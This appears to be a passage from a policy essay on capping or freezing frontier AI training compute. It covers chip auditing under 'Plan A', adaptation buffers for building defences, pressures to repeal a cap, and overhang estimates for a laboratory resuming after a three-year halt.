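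Governments would also agree to show each other all their AI research. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as the main way they would decide what to regulate. Officials could see which lines of work were risky, so they wouldn't have to ban the whole field in advance. But the trailing country could also learn every method the leading one discovers, and outsiders could learn them from a leak.

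Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips are in places it can audit. The number of missing chips matters more than the percentage, as Scher and colleagues argue about unmonitored chips in general. If China had the equivalent of a million H100s, the remaining 1.5% would equal 15,000 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier for Grok 4, those chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about six and a half months.

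The plan would also become more dangerous to abandon over time. If the agreement collapsed in 2035, developers could begin an unrestricted race with a million times as much training compute as in 2026. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, defends increasing compute when countries cooperate, but also calls for measures beforehand that would make chips easier to control if cooperation ended.

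### Using the delay to prepare defences

A government could instead accept that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread, and use the time before then to make them less harmful. Pilz and colleagues want leading developers to test their models for such capabilities and tell governments what they find. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it spreads more widely.

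If a new frontier model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, governments could use the time before followers match it to restrict the necessary laboratory equipment and require companies that synthesise DNA to screen their orders. If the model can find flaws in software, its developer could use it to repair important programs before weaker models can be used to attack them. Pilz and colleagues also advise developers to be cautious about publishing the weights of advanced models, because publication would immediately end the delay before followers catch up.

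Preparation helps less when attacking is easier than defending. For example, even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. Scher and colleagues add that even if defenders eventually win, attackers may be ahead for a while. They doubt that defences would be enough against superintelligence, which might invent kinds of attack nobody has prepared for.

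This approach also conflicts with freezing the frontier, because it relies on the leaders discovering dangerous capabilities first. Suppose the leader stops just before its models can help a novice make a pathogen, and a follower overtakes it three or four years later. The follower becomes the first to have that ability, and if it doesn't test for it or tell anyone, the government gets no warning.

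A freeze doesn't lengthen the buffer much for capabilities the leader already has, either. Followers would still reach the old frontier, with some delay if they had relied on copying new models. But a freeze can provide a few years in which nobody has the next capability. Governments could use those years to build general defences such as DNA screening, which don't require them to know exactly what is coming.

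The frozen leader would still have more chips than most followers. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders can run many copies of their models for defence, even when those models are only slightly better than the attackers'. After a follower overtakes it, the frozen leader might still be able to search more programs for flaws than the follower.

Governments could also keep some warning of new capabilities under a cap. The MIRI draft provides for testing models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors could see what new methods can do. Under a ceiling like Aguirre's, the leaders could keep improving their methods, so a new capability would probably appear first in one of the largest permitted models. In both cases, the warning depends on developers using their best methods where inspectors can see them.

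### Pressure to lift the cap

As followers approach the capped frontier, the cap protects people less, but the companies it halted still lose as much business as before. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists several ways a ceiling on training compute could end suddenly. A law might expire, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a "Sputnik moment", when a rival's success causes alarm, as the Soviet satellite did in 1957.

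Companies would also lobby for repeal, and investors who had paid for data centres would want to use them. Barnett expects restraint to become politically harder as people and businesses come to depend on AI, although letting them keep existing models would reduce the difficulty.

Even governments that still believed in the cap might abandon it. Scher and colleagues describe leaders who suspect that a secret project is close to building superintelligence. They would have to either keep the agreement and risk losing to that project, or withdraw to build superintelligence themselves. A cap is therefore most likely to end when a rival seems close to superintelligence and governments feel they have little time to be careful.

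### Whether halted laboratories would leap ahead

Many people fear that a halted laboratory would jump forward once it resumed, an effect known as overhang. AI Impacts describes two simple models. In one, the laboratory catches up with where it would have been without the halt. In the other, it resumes where it stopped and advances at its old rate, so a two-year halt delays it by two years. AI Impacts expects the actual outcome to fall between the two.

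The table shows the range for a three-year halt. It assumes that methods improve threefold a year unless research stops, that chips give 30% more computation per dollar each year, and that the leader's training compute would have grown fivefold a year without the halt.

| The leader after three years | Effective compute relative to the day of the halt |
|---|---|
| Never halted | 3,375× |
| Resumes with its old budget, research continued elsewhere | 59× |
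| Resumes with its old budget, research also stopped | 2.2× |

The 59-fold gain comes almost entirely from methods that others developed during the halt. The laboratory could get this gain with its first new training run, recovering half of the progress it missed on a logarithmic scale. To recover the rest, it would need about 57 times more compute, which would probably take years to build unless it had kept buying chips for other work.

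There are good reasons to doubt that it would recover everything. AI Impacts suggests that a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had already done one of 10²⁷. A laboratory that had kept advancing would also have earned more revenue, attracted more staff and used better AI tools in its research. These arguments apply mainly to very large new training runs, and less to the 59-fold jump, because repeating a run at the old cost takes only 2.2 times as many operations.

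A sudden jump would leave researchers little time just before models become dangerous, when they may learn most about safety. Effective limits on research would make the jump much smaller, as the last row shows. The jump would also be smaller after lifting a ceiling that had allowed research than after ending a complete halt, because the leaders would already be using the newer methods.

AI Impacts therefore prefers a cap that rises gradually, or safety tests of large training runs, to a cap that ends all at once. But a government lifting its cap because a rival was about to overtake it would be unlikely to do so gradually.
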